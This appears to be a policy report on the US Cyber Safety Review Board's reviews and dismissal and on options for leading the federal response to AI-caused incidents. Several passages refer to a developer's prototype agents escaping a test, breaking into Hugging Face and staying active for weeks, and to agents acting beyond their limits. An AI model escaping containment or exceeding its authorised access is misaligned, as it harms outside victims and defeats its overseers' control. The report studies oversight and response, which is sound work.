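The view does not hold for the intrusion. If CISA had been fully staffed in July and the FBI had opened a case on the first day, they could have helped Hugging Face read its logs and might have traced the agents to OpenAI sooner. But neither agency would have been responsible for examining OpenAI's test or checking that the company had stopped every version of the model.

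Stricter enforcement would not fill that gap quickly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law may not make clear what consequences a developer should face. An FTC investigation could expose misleading safety claims, but it is poorly suited to finding agents that are still loose, and the FTC is not a regular member of the Cyber Response Group. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, asked Congress at the December hearing to make developers report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators". Congress would first have to decide which regulator is relevant when a developer's own agents carry out an intrusion.

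## The Cyber Safety Review Board's investigations and its dissolution

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the causes of serious cyber incidents for the federal government from 2022 until January 2025 and completed three reviews. The last, which followed Chinese hackers' reading of American officials' email, examined Microsoft's own conduct. No independent body conducted a similar review of OpenAI after the July 2026 breach. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members during a fourth review and has not announced new ones.

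### How the board worked

The board's job was to find causes, not assign guilt. President Biden ordered its creation in Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds compromise came to light. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) cites that order and the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the department's founding law, as its legal basis. Congress never passed a law specifically for the board.

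By early 2024 the board had 15 members, a mix of private experts and officials from the agencies that lead on cybersecurity, including CISA, the FBI and the NSA. CISA's director appointed the standing members in coordination with a senior official at the department. According to CISA's FAQ, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), private members served in a personal capacity, and had to disclose their finances and be able to get a security clearance. If a case might touch a member's employer, a competitor or an investment, the department's career ethics lawyers decided whether that member had to stand aside.

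The board could review only cases assigned by the president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or CISA's director. The secretary had to convene it whenever a significant cyber incident led to a Unified Coordination Group under PPD-41. In other cases, the officials considered how severe the incident was, whether it had exposed wider weaknesses, whether others had already analysed it at length and whether a review was likely to improve security. They could also consider any other factor in the public interest, so the list did little to limit their choice.

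The board had no subpoena power and could not order anyone to follow its advice. People from about 100 companies and other organisations still took part in its first two reviews.

CISA managed, supported and funded the board, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and the board's recommendations went to the secretary through CISA's director. CISA also helps victims of cyberattacks, so it was running a board that might later examine what those victims had done wrong. The arrangement caused little visible trouble until the fourth review.

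### Log4j and Lapsus$

The first review concerned Log4j, a free software component that a great many programs use to record their own activity. Researchers discovered serious flaws in it in late 2021, and the board examined the flaws and the effort to repair them. Its main finding was that the problem was endemic, meaning that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years. The board recommended better reporting, monitoring of threats and changes in security culture, according to *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) by Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted Executive Order 14028 and later worked at CISA and on the board.

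As evidence of the review's impact, CISA noted that the internet company Cloudflare still ranked Log4j among the top targets for attack in 2023. The ranking supports the board's forecast, but it does not show that the review made anyone safer. It may even mean that too few organisations had taken the board's advice.

The second review examined how Lapsus$, a group of hackers, used simple methods to extort money from large organisations in health care, government and manufacturing. The board recommended phishing-resistant login systems. It also recommended better security at telephone companies to counter SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a carrier to move a victim's number to another phone and then receives the victim's login codes.

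The board's report came out in August 2023. In November the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, and its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, noted that the commission was acting on the board's recommendation. The rules are the clearest practical result of the first two reviews, and they depended on an agency that could impose requirements on telephone companies.

Specialists were less impressed by the reports themselves. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing held on 17 January 2024, when the board had published only these two reports. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company for small businesses, testified that their recommendations amounted to patching software and using better authentication, which her field already knew. She compared the reports to an air crash report that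 blames the pilot for flying into the ground. She wanted the board to trace each point at which an organisation's procedures had failed, as a British report had done within six months of WannaCry, the 2017 attack that hit the National Health Service.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, said the Lapsus$ report mostly seemed to repeat other people's recommendations. Greene, who later reached a similar view, thinks the board should not have taken the case because industry already knew Lapsus$ well and the government had no special insight to add. He considers Log4j a borderline case that probably deserved a review because the flaw had spread so widely.

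The board also never reviewed SolarWinds, although Executive Order 14028 required it to begin with the events behind the coordination group of December 2020. CISA says the White House and the department considered Log4j the most important first use of the board's expertise. Starting with Log4j was defensible in early 2022, when defenders were still dealing with the flaw, but it does not explain why the board never reviewed SolarWinds afterward. Miller told the Senate that SolarWinds was partly an attack on identity systems, the software that checks who may log in. A review might have drawn attention to such systems well before Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's in 2023.

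### The Microsoft review

On 11 August 2023, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas announced that the Cyber Safety Review Board would examine a recent intrusion into Microsoft's email service and the security of cloud companies' identity systems generally. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the attack and Microsoft's response in detail.

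The hackers, a group called Storm-0558 with ties to China, entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals in May and June 2023. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The attack worked as follows:

1. The hackers obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. A login system uses such a key to stamp tokens, the digital passes that let users in.
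2. They used the key to make their own tokens, which Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes as well.

With the key and the flaw, the group could read essentially any account on the service worldwide. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

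The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using an alert its analysts had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Few other victims had bought that licence, so most could not have seen the intrusion in their own records. Hugging Face likewise noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. In both cases, the company whose systems had failed needed an outsider's information to understand what had happened.

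#### Evidence and findings

The board interviewed 20 organisations. Microsoft gave it extensive briefings and written answers, and the board also heard from Google, Amazon and Oracle, the FBI, CISA, the affected departments and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Microsoft had worked through 46 theories about the theft of the key, but when the board finished, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had got it.

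The board used evidence from Microsoft's competitors to judge whether its mistakes were normal for the industry. Google, for example, recorded many of the tokens it issued so that it could recognise a token it had not issued. Amazon signed each request so that the signature authorised only one action. The board could therefore show that practical defences already existed, which Microsoft could hardly have established by investigating only itself. An AI developer reporting on its own failed sandbox has the same limitation, because it cannot see whether a rival's sandbox would have worked.

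The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It gave seven grounds:

- Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors.
- It had not detected the loss of its key by itself.
- Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
- In 2021 it had let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
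- It had been slow to correct a false public statement about the intrusion.
- In January 2024 it had disclosed a separate intrusion by a different country's hackers.
- Its products were so important that it had to meet the highest standards.

The errors with the key and the comparison with competitors support much of the board's conclusion by themselves. The January intrusion and the importance of Microsoft's products are weaker grounds. The board had not investigated that intrusion, and the products' importance is a reason to expect good security from the company but doesn't show that its security was poor.

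Microsoft's false statement about how hackers got the key is the best example of what an outside investigator can add. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft wrote on its blog that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post unchanged, and told the board that the errors were "not material".

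The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk properly. It kept asking Microsoft about a correction. On 5 March 2024 Microsoft promised an update "in the near future", and it added a correction a week later.

Persistence was enough here because Microsoft was willing to answer most questions. But it refused to describe its deliberations about the correction, saying they were confidential legal advice. A subpoena would probably not have changed that, since subpoenas do not normally override the protection for such advice. A subpoena would have mattered much more if Microsoft had declined to meet the board at all.

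#### Recommendations and results

The board dated its report 20 March 2024, and the department published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The review took just under eight months from assignment to publication, which is quick for an inquiry of this depth but too slow to help contain an incident.

The report contains more than 20 recommendations. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with deadlines, and to consider postponing new features until security had improved. It asked all cloud companies to provide basic security logs at no extra charge, promptly correct significant errors in their public statements, and report suspected attacks by foreign states even when no law required it. It also wanted CISA to check every year which safeguards the major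 providers had adopted and to publish the results, including the names of companies that refused to answer. Publishing these comparisons would have put some pressure on companies to follow the advice without making the board a regulator.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a company-wide message that, as Greene recounts, told staff to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Greene is right to call this a considerable achievement for a board less than three years old, although he advised the review and is not a neutral judge of it. Microsoft had also started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the review was under way. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), which board member Rob Joyce wrote days after the board's report was published, already credited the company with significant effort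 to improve its older systems. The review probably added pressure to a reform that also had other causes. A directive to staff is also weak evidence of how much safer Microsoft's customers became.

### Members, competitors and subpoenas

The private members knew how companies build and defend their systems, but many worked for companies with a stake in the industry. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* reported that the new members included Katie Nickels of the security firm Red Canary and Jamil Jaffer, a partner at a venture capital firm. Wheeler told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that an air safety board set up the same way would consist of the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline's chief revenue officer. She also doubted that people with other full-time jobs had the time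 or freedom to investigate thoroughly.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, made a sharper version of this criticism in 2025. CISA's director appointed the board's members, and companies deal with CISA constantly. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he argued that an executive might "curry favor" with the director to win a seat and then investigate a competitor. He also warned that a company might refuse to share information with the board because outsiders could not see how members were chosen or how the board decided who should stand aside.

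The usual reply is that a board without ties to industry would know too little. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the Senate that such a board would be so remote from the systems it studied "as to make its work nearly meaningless". He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to stand aside. This is better than relying on ethics rules alone, because if everyone who understands a company's technology has worked for it or a rival, strict rules may keep the board fair but leave it with nobody able to investigate.

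Subpoena power was even more contentious. In the spring of 2023 the department asked Congress to put the board into law and let it issue subpoenas, a request that soon drew questions in the House (Mitchell, 2023, *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request*). Under the proposal, the board could have used a subpoena only after failing to get the information voluntarily, and only its federal members could have voted for one. Miller objected that this would still look like companies compelling their competitors, and that it would make CISA an adversary of the businesses it was meant to help.

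The main proposals differed as follows.

| Who | Membership | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | Full-time investigators in an independent civilian agency | Yes, but only for an independent board |
| Miller | Industry was divided, but wanted open selection and clear rules for standing aside | Not before the government knew what the new cyber reporting law would provide |
| Herr | A full-time core, part-time experts and substitutes | Yes, separate from punishment and regulation |
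| Biden administration | Officials and private experts | Limited, with private members excluded from the vote |
| Greene | Officials and private experts, with temporary voting members for each case | Limited, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board |

Miller's argument about timing has become less convincing, because CIRCIA's reporting rule was still unfinished in November 2026. The argument was also weak in principle. Herr compared a CIRCIA report to the label on a folder and a board investigation to the papers inside. A company that files within 72 hours can describe what it has found but will rarely know why its defences failed.

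Miller was more persuasive about confidentiality. His members wanted a law that exempted material given to the board from public records requests, lawsuits and enforcement. But if the law covered every document a company chose to hand over, it could keep courts and regulators from getting evidence they would otherwise have obtained. CIRCIA's compromise, which protects the report but not the records behind it, would work better for the board.

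Wheeler wanted the board to work without classified information, because security clearances shrink the pool of investigators and small businesses need advice they can read. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that an inquiry involving national defence might have to use secret evidence. The Microsoft review suggests that both needs can be met. The board's members held or could obtain clearances and heard from the intelligence agencies, yet they published a detailed report that any customer could use.

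### The Salt Typhoon review

The board's fourth case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone and internet companies. It was an obvious choice because the operation affected communications across the country, and the board could question both the companies and the agencies that had dealt with them. Greene served on the board for this review while holding a senior post at CISA.

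The board's investigation ran into trouble because the response to the hack was still under way. In late 2024 CISA was helping companies find and remove the hackers, and it also housed the board that would judge how the hackers had got in. Companies, including victims, worried that CISA would pass on what they told its technicians. Greene spent much of his time from late autumn until he left on 20 January 2025 assuring them that it would not.

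According to Greene, some companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA, whose sole mission was defence. The FBI and the NSA also had seats on the board, but companies associated the board less closely with them than with CISA. Greene thinks the board's perceived lack of independence was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design.

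This is a former official's account, but it is consistent with companies' incentives, since a company under attack has to tell the people helping it what it would rather keep from an investigator. An AI developer would have at least as much to fear if the CISA staff who helped it contain an escaped agent then reported to a review board.

Greene proposes waiting until responders have contained an incident before starting a review. This would avoid competing demands on the same staff, but evidence could be lost in the meantime because logs expire and people forget. In the Microsoft case, victims without the premium licence could never recover records of the earlier activity. The government could reduce this risk by securing a promise on the first day to preserve evidence, even if interviews had to wait for weeks.

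### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security issued a memorandum ending all memberships on its advisory committees. The Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI Safety and Security Board lost all their members. The AI board had advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure but had not investigated incidents, so its loss did not reduce the government's capacity to investigate them.

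The department said it was trying to cut costs, according to a Defense One report cited in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The order covered every committee, so it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry in particular. Cutting costs was still a weak reason to end that inquiry, since the members had other jobs and much of a review's cost is its support staff. The department could have let the members finish and then disbanded the board.

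In May 2025, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and three other Democratic senators wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem that the dismissals had effectively ended the Salt Typhoon review, and demanded that she restore the board immediately. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, had told senators in February that the department planned to restore the board "at the right time". Garbarino wanted the department to review the board's structure first.

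### Greene's proposals

In September 2025 Greene set out how he would rebuild the board. He pointed out that the administration had repealed other cyber orders but kept the one that created the board, so the department could in principle appoint new members without waiting for Congress. His main proposals were:

- Review specific incidents, and leave hacker groups and general issues to others.
- Take only cases with serious national effects, where a review would improve security and would not duplicate someone else's work.
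- Wait until the incident is over, and accept that the board may have no active case for long periods.
- Between cases, have the staff follow up earlier recommendations and study trends.
- Add temporary voting members when a case needs special knowledge or several regular members must stand aside.
- Give the board a limited power to compel cooperation.
- Move it out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and bar it from special access to other agencies' response work.

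Most of these proposals are sensible, and the last responds directly to the problem that Salt Typhoon exposed. Moving the board under the National Cyber Director is more doubtful. The director works in the White House, so the move would separate the board from CISA's technicians and bring it closer to the president's political staff. The board might then find it difficult to criticise a company the president favoured, or an agency he had just reorganised.

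Greene also wants the board to refuse any case that will not produce "tangible results", but nobody can reliably predict which cases will. When the Microsoft review began, for example, the company had not yet published the explanation that the board later got it to correct. The test helps rule out cases like Lapsus$, where the main facts were already public, but officials could also use it to avoid an awkward investigation.

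### An empty board in late 2026

The nationwide halt to flights on 13 November 2026 was one of four large failures within six days. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and a classified NSA network went down. Officials and companies said they had found no sign of an attack. As Hanson reported, the affected organisations were largely left to investigate themselves.

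Their explanations differ. Microsoft blamed a defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic and having nearly 14 percent of its capacity already offline. The aviation agency's first findings pointed to two sites that had flooded its network with data. L3Harris, a contractor, was installing a new router at one of them and was investigating with the agency. The NSA cited routine maintenance.

A Microsoft executive also said that AI tools had not caused the company's outage. Warner suspected that AI was contributing indirectly, by exposing flaws that organisations then rushed to repair faster than their systems could absorb the changes. Both could be right, because a hurried repair can break a system even if no AI tool touched it. No federal agency has published an analysis of the four failures together, so the public cannot independently check either claim.

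The former Cyber Safety Review Board could have reviewed these cases if officials had assigned them. Its charter used PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident, which does not require an attacker. But none of the board's three completed reviews concerned an accident, and, as Hanson notes, nobody can know whether it would have examined these cases.

Robert Silvers, the board's former chair, argued that AI had made independent reviews more necessary because it sped up attacks. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, a commentary of 20 November, Rosenzweig (2026) wanted an outside body to test the companies' self-serving explanations. Rosenzweig also noted that the post of National Cyber Director was vacant and that the Senate seemed likely to block the president's latest nominee for director of CISA. A restored board would therefore have had no permanent official in charge at either its former host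 agency or the one Greene suggested.

Congress is considering two replacements for the board, both with a remit that includes AI. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill for an independent board with subpoena power, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal for a board inside CISA. Both proposals face the same January deadline as the other AI bills.

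### Weaknesses in law and in practice

The board's most damaging weakness was that it had no statute of its own. The department could therefore remove every member in a day, during an investigation, without repealing the order that had created the board. A law with fixed terms and grounds for removal would have made this harder, but Congress would still have had to fund the board, and a president could still have left seats empty.

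The Board's lack of subpoena power was also a legal weakness, but there is little sign that it harmed the completed reviews. Microsoft and many others cooperated. The risk was that the next company might see the damage to Microsoft's reputation and refuse to take part. Greene suggests that the administration could grant some power to compel cooperation. However, subpoena power and reliable protection against lawsuits and public records requests would almost certainly require an act of Congress. The Biden administration sought legislation to grant subpoena power.

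A president or secretary could have fixed other faults without Congress, because they came from Executive Order 14028 and the board's charter. These faults included CISA's control over appointments and support, the vague standard for choosing cases, and the lack of temporary voting members. The department could also have published its reasons for selecting members and asking them to stand aside, since nothing in the board's legal basis seems to have required it to keep those reasons secret.

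The remaining weaknesses came from decisions by officials and the board. Officials skipped SolarWinds although the order had called for a review of it, chose a well-known hacker group for the second review and started the Salt Typhoon inquiry while companies were still fighting the intruders. The advice in the first two reports was often too general to show organisations where their own procedures had failed. A statute alone would not have prevented any of this. The Microsoft review was much better under the same weak legal basis, because the board examined one definable incident, compared the company with its competitors and kept questioning an explanation that the evidence did not support.

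## Options for who leads the response

When an AI system causes an incident that nobody directed, no federal agency is responsible for dealing with the developer. Someone has to find out which systems are running, get them stopped and check that they stay off. The five options below would give that job to different bodies. Whichever body gets it also needs a rule for when to step in, which could be modeled on two existing systems.

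### Assigning incidents by cause or by harm

The federal Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex, part of the government's disaster plans, assigns a lead agency based partly on who owns or regulates the source of the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles an accident at a commercial power plant because it licenses the plant. The Department of Energy and the Pentagon handle accidents at their own sites. If the material is unlicensed or nobody knows where it came from, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads the response inland and the Coast Guard leads it on the coast. The FBI investigates any deliberate release, regardless of who owned the material.

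Nobody licenses frontier AI developers, so the ownership test would work only for AI that an agency runs itself. The provision for unknown sources is more useful. Between 11 and 20 July, the system that attacked Hugging Face was of unknown origin. The FBI was the only agency with a reason to look for its owner, and it would have been looking for a suspect.

Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, publishes a list naming a lead department for each kind of emergency, so that each department knows what to plan for. An entry can describe a cause, such as terrorism, which the Home Office leads on, or an effect, such as a power failure, which falls to the energy department. The list can also name different departments for response and recovery, as it does for floods. If the right department isn't obvious, the Cabinet Office decides. This system is quick, but it works best for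 emergencies that somebody foresaw. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a long-term "chronic" risk, so a duty officer could not have used it to find out whom to call about an escaped AI agent.

On the first day, harm is a better basis than cause for choosing the lead agency, because responders can see the harm, while the cause may stay unclear even to a well-equipped victim. According to a letter of 17 November that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, major US banks have reported AI agents getting into customers' accounts without authorisation, and in some cases the bank cannot tell whether the customer sent the agent. Choosing by cause would leave such a case without a lead agency until someone had found the cause. Relying on harm alone, however, would send every agency to the bank and none to the developer.

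The government should therefore use both, with a rule for handing over. The nuclear plans offer a model here too. Under the 2008 version of the annex, the Department of Energy ran radiation monitoring at first and the EPA took over later, once the emergency was stable, the releases had stopped and other agencies had promised the necessary resources. An agency could not pass on a problem that was still out of control. For AI, the rule might work like this:

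1. The agency responsible for the visible harm starts at once and keeps that job throughout. This would be CISA for a break-in, or Health and Human Services for a hospital.
2. The FBI looks for a person behind the incident.
3. If the attacker seems to be an AI agent and nobody knows whose, a "developer lead" named in advance asks every frontier developer within a day to check its own systems.
4. Once evidence points to one developer, the developer lead takes charge of getting the system stopped, whether or not the FBI has finished.
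5. If the FBI concludes that nobody directed the system, it passes its remaining work, such as finding other victims, to the developer lead. It keeps that work until the developer lead accepts it.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had told law enforcement that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. A round of calls the next day would have reached OpenAI three days before the company made the connection itself. OpenAI might still have missed the connection, given how it handled the June alert, but its staff would at least have known which victim to search their logs for. The developer lead would then have had work to do until 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of its prototype.

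Criminals now use AI agents routinely, so Step 3 could lead to daily requests for developers to search everything, which they would soon ignore. The developer lead would have to save these requests for attacks that look unusual, and it would sometimes choose wrongly.

### The options side by side

The costs and times in this table are rough estimates, except CAISI's cost range, which comes from think tanks' recommendations for its whole budget.

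| Option | Legal instrument | Who deals with the developer | New powers | Staff and cost | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI annex to PPD-41 | Presidential directive | CISA, with CAISI advising; the FBI keeps threat response | None | About five people for each CAISI desk staffed day and night | Weeks to sign, then six months or more to write and practise procedures |
| B. AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Presidential designation | CISA, as the sector's agency | None unless Congress adds them | A new sector team at CISA | A day to announce, then about a year to organise |
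| C. CAISI as lead for AI-caused incidents | Executive order, ideally followed by a statute | CAISI | None until Congress acts | $59 million to $100 million a year | A year or more |
| D. Permanent White House unit | Executive order or statute | The unit | It can summon agencies but not give companies orders | A few dozen people | Weeks, if the president extends the Super Intelligence Force |
| E. New agency | Act of Congress | The agency | Whatever Congress grants | Probably several hundred people and more than $100 million a year | Two years or more |

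### Option A: an AI annex to PPD-41

The president would add a short annex to the 2016 directive. The FBI and CISA would keep their present roles, and both would have to bring in CAISI when an AI system might have caused an incident. The annex should have CISA deal with the developer, because the FBI may later have to investigate that company.

This is the cheapest option. A desk staffed around the clock needs about five people, allowing for leave and sickness, so CAISI could provide an adviser at any hour without growing much. The agreement would also be quick to sign, but the detailed procedures could take much longer, as the unfinished work under the 2016 annex shows.

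Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this annex, but the recommendations in a November 2025 CNAS study come close. They would connect the agencies and companies involved in a response, but they name no lead. AI companies would help CISA update its playbooks and join the information-sharing centre that the AI Action Plan called for. The study also recommends working with other countries, even adversaries, to respond to AI incidents in real time. PPD-41 would allow all of this. An annex should also suit Republicans who want to use existing law before writing more, since it would put no new duties on companies. CISA also has supporters in Congress. A statement at a House hearing in June called it "the lead civilian agency for critical infrastructure cybersecurity", according to Tech Policy Press.

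CISA cannot respond to incidents it doesn't hear about. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, told a House hearing on 2 December that incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way" until the CIRCIA reporting rule takes effect (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). In his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". That request fits having CISA lead better than it fits building a new institution.

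The main weakness is that an adviser usually waits to be called. FBI agents and CISA technicians may not call if they think they are looking at an ordinary hack, and in the July breach nobody outside OpenAI had any reason at first to suspect anything else. The annex therefore depends on the FBI or CISA contacting CAISI within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent might be involved, which can be checked in the first five incidents that turn out to be AI-caused. If they are late in two of the five, the government should give CAISI a role that doesn't depend on an invitation.

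### Option B: AI as a critical infrastructure sector

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) urged the president to designate AI as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote it, want CISA to be the lead agency. In an interview for *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Maksimov said they chose CISA because it already manages eight sectors, has a legal mandate to protect infrastructure, and is used to problems that cross industries.

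Designation would give developers access to federal services, often free, including security software, current threat intelligence and help with incidents. It would also give CISA a standing relationship with the developers, so its staff would already know which engineer to call in an emergency.

CISA has a four-part test for new sectors:

- The members must provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
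- Disrupting them must do debilitating harm to security, the economy or public health.
- Existing arrangements must be failing to manage the risks across the sector.
- The sector must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings.

AI has a good case on the last three parts. The July breach is evidence about existing arrangements, and so many businesses now build on a handful of models that a long failure would spread quickly. The first part is harder because the report defines the sector broadly, to include model developers, data centres, chip designers, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. They depend on one another but face different dangers. Iranian drones have struck Amazon data centres, and a team that works mainly on drones and power supplies may know little about why an AI agent ignores its limits. A sector limited to companies that train and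 run frontier models would be more useful for incident response.

The Department of Homeland Security can designate critical infrastructure quickly, but coordination can take longer to set up. It designated election systems with a single announcement in January 2017, but the council through which federal, state and local officials were to work together did not form until October. Naming an agency to oversee a sector also doesn't give it expertise. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a December 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that none of the agencies responsible for the existing sectors had produced a complete assessment of AI's risks to those sectors.

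Agencies would probably fight over the lead role. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that naming a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war, because Commerce and the Treasury have become more prominent on AI under this administration. Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, though perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. CISA would be competing for the role without a permanent head. A letter published by Senate Democrats complained about the vacancy and asked Homeland Security to produce a plan by 1 July for coordinating the national response to AI-enabled hacking.

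The more serious problem is that this system exists to protect its members. It is very well suited to handling model theft, sabotage and attacks on data centres, but if a developer's agents broke into someone else's network, CISA would have to press a company it normally defends, and designation would give it no new means of doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation partly recognises this limit, since it separately asks Congress to let the government set security baselines.

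If designation makes developers more open, as its supporters hope, at least one leading developer should tell CISA within a year about an escape inside its own systems before any outsider knows of it. If none does, and such escapes later come to light, designation will have given the companies federal services without getting the government the warnings it needs.

### Option C: CAISI as lead for AI-caused incidents

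CAISI would lead the response whenever a model's own behaviour caused the incident. CISA would still help the victims, and the FBI would continue to handle AI-enabled crime.

CAISI is the obvious candidate on expertise, because it already tests frontier models and has a better chance than CISA of reproducing what an agent did. Supporters can cite CNAS's 2025 recommendation that the government make CAISI its "interagency lead for AI risks", although this comes from the part of the study on knowing what AI systems can do, which is separate from the part on incident response. For coordination on national security risks, CNAS proposed a working group run jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. It wanted CAISI to be the government's main source of knowledge about AI, which is a smaller role than taking charge during an emergency.

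Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similarly limited proposal. In a letter of 13 October, they asked the administration for a "coordinated national response around standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted CAISI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with the developers, and to lead work on safety standards, including standards for keeping agents inside their test environments. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that they also wanted CAISI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites, with universities and other outside evaluators doing some of the work.

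All of this would make CAISI a better lead, but the two senators did not ask in their October letter for it to become one. In their November letter, which described the banks' problem, they proposed that NIST write standards for defensive AI and that CISA get the tools to hospitals, banks and utilities. They also asked the Super Intelligence Force for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities". Even these two sympathetic senators had therefore left the choice of lead to the White House.

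CAISI's recent history makes the choice harder. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its model test results (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI still had no permanent leader. The AI researcher Collin Burns had lost the post in April after four days, and Khanna (2026) reported a common belief that the reason was the administration's hostility to his former employer. CAISI would struggle to reassure the public during an incident if it could not keep a director or publish its findings.

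CAISI might also have to judge its own work. Its researchers reportedly praised the Fable 5 safeguards. If those safeguards had later failed badly, CAISI would have led the response to a failure its own testers had not predicted. It could reduce this conflict by keeping testers and responders in separate teams, but it doesn't have enough staff to do so.

Congress has considered giving some of CAISI's work a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee (2026) published a House bill text from June that covers federal evaluations of AI systems, including flaws and vulnerabilities that result from them, and support for voluntary standards. Authority to evaluate a model is useful in an incident, but a company could still refuse to hand over its logs unless Congress also required it to cooperate.

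The main weakness of Option C without a statute is that CAISI's access depends on developers' goodwill. Developers cooperate with tests before a release partly because a good result helps them, but they have no such incentive to cooperate with an inquiry into an AI system's escape. The option therefore depends on developers giving CAISI the logs and model access it asks for within two days, even when the answers may embarrass them. A single refusal that delayed containment would show that CAISI needs legal powers before it can lead.

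### Option D: a permanent White House unit

The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period ends in February. The president could replace the Force with a permanent unit that receives notice of serious AI incidents, decides which agency does what, and deals with the developer's leaders.

Such a unit would have plenty of influence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Few companies would ignore a call from that group, and few agencies would refuse it staff. But the Force has no legal powers of its own, and an executive order could let a successor compel a developer only if existing law allowed it.

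Several members of Congress have asked for an existing White House office to take the lead. In December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, asked the National Cyber Director to take a leading role in preparing for AI-enabled attacks (Friedman 2025, *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*). They were reacting to Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The senators noted that the AI system had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human involvement. In another letter, summarised by Capitol Releases, members of Congress asked the director's office to coordinate with CISA, NIST, CAISI and the White House budget office on the software flaws that AI tools can find.

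Placing the unit in that office would solve part of the permanence problem. Congress created the office by law in January 2021, so a later president could not abolish it by executive order. Its first director took up the post that July after Senate confirmation. A president can still leave the job empty, however, and it was reportedly vacant again in November.

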